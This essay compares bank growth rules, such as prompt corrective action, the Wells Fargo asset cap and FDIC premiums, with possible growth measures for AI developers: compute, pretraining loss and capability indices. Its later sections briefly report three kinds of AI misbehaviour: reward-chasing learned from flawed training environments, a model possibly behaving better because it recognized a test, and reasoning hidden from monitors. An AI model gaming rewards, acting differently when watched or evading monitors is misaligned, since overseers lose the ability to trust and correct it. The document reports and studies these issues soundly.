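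The law already lets regulators act before capital falls. If they find that an adequately capitalized bank is in an unsafe condition, they can treat the bank as undercapitalized and limit its growth. Before using this power, they must give notice and offer a hearing. Regulators generally preferred other orders. The inspectors general found that they had used this power only twice between 2006 and early 2010.

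Before the crisis, GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) pointed to the weakness of relying on capital. In 2011, 23 of the 29 experts in GAO's survey wanted to change the scheme, and GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, such as poor loan quality or heavy lending to a single industry. The inspectors general suggested aggressive growth as a possible trigger. But earlier triggers only help if regulators respond to them. After the failures of 2023, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) still found weaknesses in how the Federal Reserve and the FDIC escalate their concerns.

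### The cost to borrowers and to recovery

A growth limit can hurt borrowers as well as banks, especially if many banks run short of capital in a recession. An industry group told GAO that the scheme makes downturns worse because it forces banks to hold capital they could otherwise use to absorb losses. A bank with low profits may also need new, better-paying loans to recover. Alan Greenspan made a similar argument against the 1985 rule.

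The growth rule partly allows for this, since a bank can add good loans under an accepted plan as long as its capital ratio keeps improving. Its direct effect on national lending was also probably small, because only about 6% of insured banks became undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, and the ones that failed were mostly small. But the indirect effect may be larger. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay above the thresholds. This makes them safer, but a bank short of capital can also raise its ratio by lending less.

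Correia and colleagues provide better evidence on lending in *Supervising Failing Banks*, which uses a natural experiment. Some state-chartered banks alternate between state-led and federal-led examinations, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, a bank last examined by its state was likely to get a federal examiner next, for reasons unrelated to its health. The paper uses this rotation to compare otherwise similar banks under stricter and more lenient supervision.

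Banks under stricter supervision admitted more losses and paid much smaller dividends. Their chance of failing during the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed. This doesn't necessarily mean that strict supervision harmed them, because regulators decide when to close a bank, and the strict ones closed troubled banks about a year sooner. When these banks failed, the FDIC's losses relative to their assets were around 9% lower, which the authors consider sizable given an average loss of 23% of assets.

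Stricter supervision also reduced lending. Some of the lost loans may only have kept failing borrowers afloat, but lending fell in every category, including business loans, which had lower default rates in the crisis. The banks also cut staff and branches. The paper concludes that it can make sense to ease supervision temporarily in a crisis to keep credit available.

These results come from banks with less than $10 billion of assets and reflect strict supervision as a whole, so we can't tell how much of either effect a growth limit would produce alone. Losses may have fallen because the banks kept more of their profits, because regulators closed them before they could gamble, or because stricter regulators closed healthier banks. The fall in dividends suggests another remedy, since stopping dividends leaves more capital in the bank without directly preventing it from lending. The law requires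 limits on both dividends and growth as soon as a bank is undercapitalized, but a regulator acting earlier could start with dividends and limit growth only if the bank kept expanding.

### The cap on Wells Fargo

Regulators can also stop a bank from growing even when it has plenty of capital. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, to keep its total assets at or below their end-of-2017 level, about $1.95 trillion. The order came after employees under pressure to meet sales targets had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank's common equity tier 1 ratio was about 12%, nearly twice what the top capital category requires.

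The Federal Reserve could not have imposed this cap through prompt corrective action. Under the U.S. Code, a regulator that finds unsafe practices at a well capitalized bank can downgrade it only to adequately capitalized, a category the growth rule does not cover. But the law leaves regulators' other powers intact, and the Federal Reserve used its general authority to order a company to correct unsafe practices.

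The Federal Reserve imposed the cap because of poor governance. It said the bank had put growth ahead of managing its risks, but it was not responding to growth above a set rate or trying to protect a thin layer of capital. The cap gave managers a strong reason to fix the bank's controls, since every quarter of delay meant losing business, and it kept the bank from becoming even larger while they did so.

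The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap in June 2025, after more than seven years. Over that period, JPMorgan Chase, the bank's largest rival, grew from about $2.5 trillion in assets to about $4 trillion. It is hard to say whether the cap sped up the repairs at Wells Fargo, because there was no similar bank with the same faults and no cap to compare it with. Wells Fargo remained solvent throughout. Harm to borrowers was a concern in 2020, when the Federal Reserve loosened the cap so that the bank could make emergency loans to small businesses. The cap covered only total assets, so the bank could still expand activities such as advising on mergers, which earn fees and add little to the balance sheet.

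## Rules that treat fast growth itself as a warning

Rules that respond to fast growth itself are less common than limits imposed for other reasons. The growth rule for undercapitalized banks applies no matter how slowly a bank has grown, and the Federal Reserve capped Wells Fargo's size because of its poor governance. Most rules that do respond to fast growth lead regulators to examine a bank more closely or charge it more. One can lead them to limit growth, but only at banks that already have other problems.

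### "Extraordinary growth" at banks

In 1991, alongside prompt corrective action, Congress required regulators to set management standards for banks, including one for asset growth. According to the Federal Register's *Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1995), regulators decided against a maximum growth rate, which most commenters on the draft also opposed. They did not believe growth necessarily causes problems, although they thought unplanned or badly managed growth could. Under their standard, banks should grow prudently and consider how stable their new funding is, what risks they are adding and how growth affects their capital.

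Growth matters more if a bank breaks one of the standards and does not put things right. The U.S. Code's *Standards for safety and soundness* sets out the steps:

1. The regulator finds that a bank falls short, for example in how it checks borrowers, and may ask for a plan to fix the problem. The bank usually has 30 days to submit one.
2. If the bank does not submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the regulator must order it to fix the problem. The regulator may also limit the bank's growth, make it raise its capital ratio or restrict the interest it pays on deposits.
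3. If the bank went through "extraordinary growth" in the 18 months before it first fell short, the regulator must take at least one of those three extra measures.

In the eCFR's *Filing of safety and soundness compliance plan*, the Federal Reserve defines extraordinary growth as a rise in assets of more than 7.5% in any quarter of an 18-month period, at a bank that is not well capitalized. Growth of 7.5% a quarter compounds to about 34% a year. The FDIC's definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2005) used the same threshold.

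So fast growth never starts this process. It only makes extra measures mandatory, rather than optional, once a bank has failed to fix something else. The regulator can also choose whether to take the first step, which is asking for a plan.

The definition covers few banks. Silicon Valley Bank grew by more than 80% in 2021, but it was well capitalized, so its growth would not have met the definition. Undercapitalized banks generally already cannot grow without an accepted capital plan, so the provision matters mostly for adequately capitalized banks, a category that spans only one percentage point of the leverage ratio.

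The federal housing finance regulator has a similar rule. For Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large mortgage companies, the eCFR's *Definitions* also sets the threshold at 7.5% in a quarter. For the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other financial institutions, the threshold is 30% growth over six quarters, not counting these loans, known as advances. This keeps a fall in demand for advances from hiding rapid growth in the rest of the balance sheet.

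### Higher premiums for growing banks

Banks pay the FDIC a premium for deposit insurance. For most banks with less than $10 billion of assets, the FDIC starts with a uniform amount and adjusts it for several measures of risk, including asset growth above 10% over the previous year. The FDIC proposed this system in 2015 and received 484 comment letters, some about the growth measure (FDIC staff memo, 2016). It revised that measure before adopting the final rule.

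The FDIC multiplies a bank's growth above 10% by a fixed number to get the addition to its premium rate in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The table uses a multiplier of 0.06, close to the one in the FDIC's rules, and assumes a bank that pays premiums on $1 billion.

| Asset growth over the year | Points that count | Added to the premium rate | Extra premium a year |
|---|---|---|---|
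| 8% | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| 12% | 2 | 0.12 basis points | $12,000 |
| 30% | 20 | 1.2 basis points | $120,000 |
| 300% | 230 | 13.8 basis points | $1,380,000 |

The last row reflects a cap. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, growth above 240% doesn't raise a bank's rate any further. The FDIC also sets minimum and maximum rates based on a bank's examination rating, so some fast-growing banks would pay a smaller increase than the table shows.

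These sums are too small to deter a bank that wants to grow. The bank in the third row has added about $230 million of assets in a year. If it earns 2 percentage points more on them than it pays to fund them, the difference is $4.6 million a year, nearly forty times the extra premium.

The charge looks more reasonable as a price for risk. Correia and colleagues estimated that banks in the fastest-growing fifth were 0.8 percentage points more likely to fail within five years than banks with mid-range growth, or about 0.16 points a year. The FDIC loses an average of 23 cents per dollar of a failed bank's assets, so the extra expected loss is

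0.16% × 0.23 ≈ 0.037% of assets a year, or 3.7 basis points.

Given the margin of error on the 0.8 points, this figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7 basis points. A charge of 1.2 is towards the low end of that range. This is only a rough check, because the two calculations measure growth over different periods and adjust for different things.

### Off-site reviews of fast growers

A well-rated small bank may go 18 months between on-site examinations, which is long enough for it to grow by half. The FDIC therefore runs an Offsite Review Program to look for emerging problems at banks with the two best examination ratings. The FDIC Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the program flagged such banks for rapid growth, noncore funding and worsening finances. Regional offices can add other banks they are concerned about to the review.

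The FDIC reviews the finances of each bank on the list without visiting it, and can then change how it supervises the bank. FDIC staff set the criteria for the list, so they can change them without a new regulation.

In its history of off-site monitoring, the FDIC says the life cycle of failing banks is one obstacle to predicting failure, and concludes that the best way to forecast failures far in advance is to measure how risky banks are. This is a reason to screen for growth as well as for damage already visible in the accounts.

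The FDIC's *Rapid Asset Growth* (1989) proposed requiring banks to give advance notice if they expected their assets to grow by 9% or more in three months and planned to finance the growth with special funding, such as brokered deposits. Banks would have given notice by answering a question on their Call Report. The proposal would have given supervisors the most warning of any of these rules, but only if banks forecast their growth honestly.

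### Premium growth at insurers

Insurers can also grow by charging too little for risk. They collect premiums upfront and may pay the claims years later, so underpriced policies can look profitable at first. An insurer that has set aside too little for old claims can sell more policies and pay those claims with the new premiums.

US states regulate insurers, and they coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Each year the NAIC calculates 13 ratios for every property and casualty insurer, which covers risks such as fires, car accidents and lawsuits. The NAIC's *Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) Ratios Manual* (2024) defines the third ratio as the change in net premiums written. These are the premiums on policies the insurer has sold or taken over, minus what it pays other companies, called reinsurers, to take on part of the risk. The formula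 is

change = 100 × (this year's net premiums − last year's net premiums) ÷ last year's net premiums.

The NAIC treats a rise or fall of 33% or more in an insurer's net premiums as unusual. It would flag an insurer whose net premiums rose from $60 million to $84 million, an increase of 40%.

When an insurer is flagged, the regulator analyses it further. The manual suggests checking whether the insurer has enough cash and has set aside enough for claims. According to the manual, growth may be harmless if the insurer is profitable, its reserves are adequate, its mix of products is fairly stable and its premiums are low relative to its capital. If the example insurer has $50 million of capital, its net premiums are 168% of capital, well below the 300% that the NAIC treats as unusual. That is reassuring, but the regulator would still need to check the reserves.

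The NAIC's *Industry Means and Median* (2025) gives results for 2,647 of these insurers. Of the first 150 in the alphabetical list, the NAIC flagged 11 for a rise in net premiums and 5 for a fall. Further down the list, it also flagged American Guardian Shield for a rise, although the insurer had $18.8 million of capital and only $17,000 of net premiums. An analyst could quickly dismiss that warning, but an automatic ban on growth would have stopped a tiny business from getting started.

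Federal crop insurance rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, use the same 33% limits as the NAIC's growth test and require a company that falls outside them to explain why.

Fast growth can also increase the capital an insurer must hold. According to the Society of Actuaries, one such charge equals net premiums multiplied by a set factor and by a measure of the insurer's average growth. With $84 million of premiums and invented figures of 0.2 for the factor and 10% for growth, the charge would be $1.68 million, before the full formula combines it with charges for other risks. Unlike a higher premium, this charge leaves the insurer with more capital to absorb losses if the new business goes wrong.

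### Mergers and new firms

A merger can double a bank's assets without any new lending, so the definition of extraordinary growth excludes assets from mergers that regulators have approved. The FDIC also adjusts its premium measure for mergers and for purchases of failed banks, but some deals that resemble mergers still count as growth. The FDIC (2018) rejected an appeal against the premium rate of a bank that had bought all the assets and liabilities of another bank's branch. The FDIC (2023) rejected a similar appeal from a bank that had taken over assets and deposits during a realignment by its owner, which also owned other banks. Moving assets between banks with the same owner can raise one bank's premium even though the group has not grown.

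Mergers can distort the insurance test too. If a merged insurer chooses to supply combined figures for the previous year, the NAIC uses them for the comparison. Otherwise, the insurer may appear to have grown much faster than it did.

A growth rate means little for a new firm because the starting point is close to zero. The bank statute therefore treats newness itself as a warning. If a bank opened or changed hands in the 24 months before it first broke a standard and has not fixed the problem, the regulator must impose one of the three extra measures even if the bank has hardly grown. The FDIC sets insurance prices separately for banks that have had deposit insurance for less than about five years. The NAIC gives an insurer a score of 999 if it has premiums this year and had none last year, which guarantees a flag however small the insurer is.

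### Staying under the threshold

Extraordinary growth is measured over a single quarter, so a bank can avoid the label by growing steadily. A bank that grows by 7.4% every quarter is 53% larger after 18 months without ever receiving the label, while a bank that grows by 8% in one quarter and then stops does receive it. Similarly, a small bank that grows by exactly 10% a year pays no growth charge, although it is 61% larger after five years.

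A bank can also sell its loans soon after making them, as Penn Square did. A rule based only on assets would miss most of this lending.

Insurers can use reinsurance in a similar way. If the insurer with $84 million of net premiums paid another $6 million to a reinsurer, its net premiums would fall to $78 million and its growth from 40% to 30%, below the limit. It would still have sold the same policies, and would have to pay every claim itself if the reinsurer failed. Allstate Fire and Casualty passed on all its premiums in 2025, so its change in net premiums was zero, and it could double its sales without affecting the growth test. Such arrangements are common within insurance groups, and the NAIC's separate ratio for gross premiums did flag the company, whose gross premiums were 341 times its capital.

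The FDIC's off-site reviews are probably harder to avoid, since regional offices can add any bank that worries them.

### A closer look, a higher price or a restriction

| Rule | What counts as fast growth | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraordinary growth | Assets up more than 7.5%, at a bank that is not well capitalized | Any quarter in 18 months | At least one extra measure, such as a growth limit, if the bank has not fixed another problem |
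| Deposit insurance premium | Assets up more than 10% | One year | Higher premium |
| FDIC off-site review | Set by FDIC staff | Between examinations | Review, and possibly closer supervision |
| Insurers' premium test | Net premiums up or down 33% or more | One year | Further analysis |

Fast growth alone usually leads to closer scrutiny or higher charges because it is a weak predictor of failure, and these responses do little harm to the many fast growers that turn out to be sound. The NAIC warns against using its ratios alone to make important decisions, such as whether to license an insurer.

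Charging fast-growing banks a higher deposit insurance premium works even if nobody can tell which of them will fail. Each bank pays a little more because its risk is slightly higher, as young drivers do for car insurance, so the charge can be fair even to a bank that never fails. But the extra premium goes to the deposit insurance fund and does nothing to make the bank safer. A review could make the bank safer if supervisors act on what they find.

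Regulators are more willing to limit growth when they have a reason besides the growth itself. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the former regulator of savings and loans, told its officials in its *Thrift Activities* handbook to restrict growth at institutions in a "troubled condition". The law also let it restrict growth at institutions that took excessive risks or paid excessive rates for deposits.

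The main exception was the 1985 rule for savings and loans, which could limit growth even at institutions with enough capital. More than a fifth of all savings and loans were insolvent at the time, so a fast-growing one was much more likely to be in trouble than a fast-growing bank is today.

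## Measuring growth at an AI developer

A supervisor can calculate a bank's loan growth from two quarterly reports, because every bank reports its loans in dollars under the same rules. AI developers file nothing comparable. Their revenue is also in dollars, but it grows when they win customers, whether or not their models become more capable. The main candidates to replace loans as the measure of growth are training compute, effective compute, pretraining loss and capability indices.

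### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Like dollars, FLOP have a true zero, so percentage growth is meaningful. If a developer trains one model with 10^25 FLOP and the next with 4 × 10^25, anyone who calculates the growth in its training compute will get 300%.

Developers have these figures in their own records but rarely publish them, so outsiders have to estimate them from information such as how many chips a company used and for how long. The compute used to train the largest models grew roughly four- or fivefold a year for about a decade up to 2024.

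Models have since become more capable without using more training compute. GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. On Epoch AI's capability index, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A supervisor who measured growth by training compute would therefore have recorded a decline at OpenAI even though its newer model was more capable.

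Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used far less, including models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and pointed out that several US laws set their threshold at that level. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, even if nothing limited the speed of its research.

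It is also unclear which compute to count. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a smaller one. If the large model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one 10^25, the small model's training compute is either 10^25 FLOP or more than ten times that, depending on whether the total includes the large model's training. Epoch AI cites synthetic data as one reason training compute is hard to determine. A limit on the compute used in a single training run would give developers a reason to move work outside that run, much as a bank can sell loans before it has to report them.

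### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. Suppose a developer trains two models a year apart, each with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its methods become three times as efficient in between. The second model's effective compute is 6 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the first year's methods, so effective compute has grown by 200% even though training compute has not grown.

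The "three times" is hard to measure because someone has to train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. Only the developer can do this for its own secret methods, so public estimates rely on published ones.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 22 months. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about 40-fold each year, though that figure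 measures cost and reflects more than training. The table converts all three to yearly gains.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, central | 2.8 times |
| The same, slow and fast ends of the range | 1.5 and 64 times |
| Patel and Han, if the two gains multiply | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI | 40 times |

A developer whose training compute stayed flat could therefore report that its effective compute grew by 50% or by 6,300% a year, and either figure would fall within a single paper's range of estimates. Patel and Han's figure is more precise, but their largest experiments used 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of 10^26, and efficiency gains at small scale may not carry over to frontier models. These estimates are too uncertain for a regulator to base a growth trigger on.

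### Pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. To measure how well it has learned, the developer gives it text that it did not see in training and records the probability it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and the test is how much probability it puts on "chocolate". The loss is the average over all N tokens in the test:

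loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the model gave it a probability of 0.05. Perplexity is e^loss. At a perplexity of 2, the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Developers had long kept these figures private. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published them for 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The table gives some of them, as reported by 机器之心 and in KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), with the perplexity calculated from the loss.

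| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra took 21 months, but would have taken five years at the earlier rate.

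People disagree about what caused the break. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall comes partly from that backlog and should slow down. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the break is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

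Only OpenAI can repeat the measurement, because the test set comes from its private code. Nobody can compare the results directly with another company's either, because the loss depends on the test text and on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 80, equally good predictions of the whole passage give a loss per token that is 25% higher with the second. Mowshowitz suggests watching the change from one model to the next within a company, which is also how supervisors first look at a bank's growth.

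Percentages are less meaningful for loss than for FLOP, because the lowest possible loss is above zero and nobody knows by how much. Even a perfect predictor could not know which of several sensible words a writer chose. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 16%. The part of the loss above the minimum would have fallen by 47% if the minimum on this test were 0.6, and by 70% if it were 0.7.

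### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, choosing the values that best explain which models did well on which tests. Two models' scores can then be compared even if the models didn't take the same tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. Harder benchmarks can replace old ones that have become too easy.

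Anyone with access to a model can run benchmarks on it, so outsiders can compute an index for released models without the developer's help. They would need that help to compute the other three measures.

Saying that a developer's capability grew by 20% in a year has no meaning on a capability index, because the index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but it could just as well have chosen 30 and 50. The step from the first model to the second is a 15% rise on the published scale, but it would be a 67% rise on the other scale with the same models.

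This problem doesn't affect comparisons between slopes. If a score rises by 8 points in one year and 16 in the next, the second rise is twice the first on either scale. But this comparison assumes that a point represents the same gain everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

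Epoch AI's main finding is that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, an estimated acceleration of 90%. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability against steady growth and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three. One objection, raised in the forum post, is that the benchmarks may share a fault because researchers choose tests based on what current models can do, which would make agreement between two measures weaker evidence than it looks.

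It also takes more than a quarter for an index to show growth reliably. The best score rose by about 27 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 17 points a year and 4 a quarter. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, so a supervisor comparing two quarters would mostly see noise.

The industry's best score can also be a poor guide to a single company's growth. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, splits the index by developer. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the industry's best score came from whichever was ahead. A growth trigger based on the industry's rate of improvement would have flagged Anthropic a year too early.

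One measure of capability, METR's time horizon, does have real units, so its growth can be stated as a percentage. It is the time, in minutes or hours, that a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, describes how METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models, which raises yearly growth from 3.3 times to about 10 times. The figure still depends on METR's choice of tasks, most of which involve software.

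### Claude Mythos Preview: a jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic adopted the index for its safety evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, to track how its models' capabilities were growing. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of unofficial notes on those evaluations, attributes the method to Epoch AI. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, says that Anthropic's version uses different data, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

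When a model scores far above the previous trend, progress may have become faster, or the developer may have made a one-off jump, for instance by training a much larger model. Suppose a developer's score normally rises by 16 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 8 at once. Over the six months around its release, the score rises by 16 points, an annual rate of 32, although the underlying pace has not changed. A merger inflates a bank's asset growth in the same way, and bank regulators correct for it.

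METR later published a chart of Anthropic's internal scores with a recent trend of about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted the points quite well. METR rejected the idea that there had been only a jump. Both readings imply some acceleration, but a growth trigger would use quite different numbers under each, and only a few models' scores were available for choosing between them.

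### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures to argue that developers should compare their pretraining loss and build shared safety standards on it, and accepts that competitors will learn more about where OpenAI stands. Pachocki thinks the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

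*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarizes the proposal as one for "common limits". Each developer would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. The limits would depend on the level of these measurements rather than their rate of change, so a developer would face the same limit whether it took one year or five to reach it.

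According to 机器之心, Pachocki prefers loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and still shows progress after models get every question on a benchmark right. His other reasons are that loss may signal new abilities before anyone has a test for them, and that developers can measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, which carries its own risks.

That last advantage matters most for an early warning. Loan growth is useful because it appears years before the credit losses. A model's loss can be measured before the model is finished, which leaves the developer time to decide what to do with the model.

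### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. The table combines its loss figures with its internal index scores, as 机器之心 gives them.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
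| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to the spring of 2026, and roughly twice as fast from then to the unreleased November model. Anthropic's three unreleased models gained 10.5 index points in three months, a rate of 42 a year, though three models are too few to give a reliable trend.

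Kaplan agrees that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

Loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds, because that comes later. Kaplan's best example uses OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's index:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
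| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Measured by loss, OpenAI did not grow between GPT-4o and o1, but it gained 15.5 points on the index. In Epoch AI's public scores the gap is 14 points, or about ten months of progress at the pace of the best models in 2024 and 2025. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, but their scores are 10.5 points apart.

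Each measure has accelerated without a matching change in the other. In 2024 the best index score began rising almost twice as fast, while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began falling about seven times as fast, but METR found no speed-up of that size in the index. A growth trigger based on loss would have missed the first acceleration, and one based on the index would have missed or understated the second. On 5 December METR researchers offered a hypothesis to explain the gap, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more text as they work on a problem, so a better-pretrained model need not score proportionally higher.

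Kaplan's second objection is that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A developer near the limit could make its loss look worse than it is by changing how it winds down pretraining, adding a second training goal, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and still end up with an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so making it worse would do the developer almost no harm. By contrast, to get a worse index score, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie. Savings and loans similarly distorted their figures ahead of the 1985 growth rule.

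This objection is much weaker if loss is used only as a signal. Developers already measure loss carefully for their own research, and they have little reason to distort the measurement until something depends on the result.

Finally, Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to make safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan cites automated tests for misaligned behavior on four models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

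Evidence from four models at one company can't establish much, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognized the test. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves monitors unable to read it. Kaplan concedes that this happens but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

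Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Commercial interest is not an obvious explanation for this preference. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, so a limit on the index would probably restrict Anthropic first. (Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal settings and OpenAI's in the public ones, which flatters Claude somewhat.)

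### Measuring the research itself

Developers could also report on the work that produces new models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work used about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). These figures are snapshots, so they can't be used to measure growth until Anthropic has published them several times using the same definitions.

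A bank's accounts have no counterpart to the measure of oversight, because they don't record how many people review the loans. If agents take on more work each quarter and people check a smaller share of it, the gap would be directly visible in the figures.

METR has tried to estimate the pace of research from inside Anthropic. AP (2026) reported that METR concluded the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment. Banks also keep their loan files confidential, but they have to publish their total lending.

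The cause of the speed-up matters for deciding what to count. METR attributed 80% of it to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45,

where labor includes work done by AI. If research compute doubles and labor stays the same, progress speeds up by 37%. To double the pace, labor would have to double too. With an allowance for extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

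Research compute covers experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as the final training run, so it avoids some of the faults of training compute. Its growth can be stated as a percentage, and an auditor could check the figures against bills and chip records.

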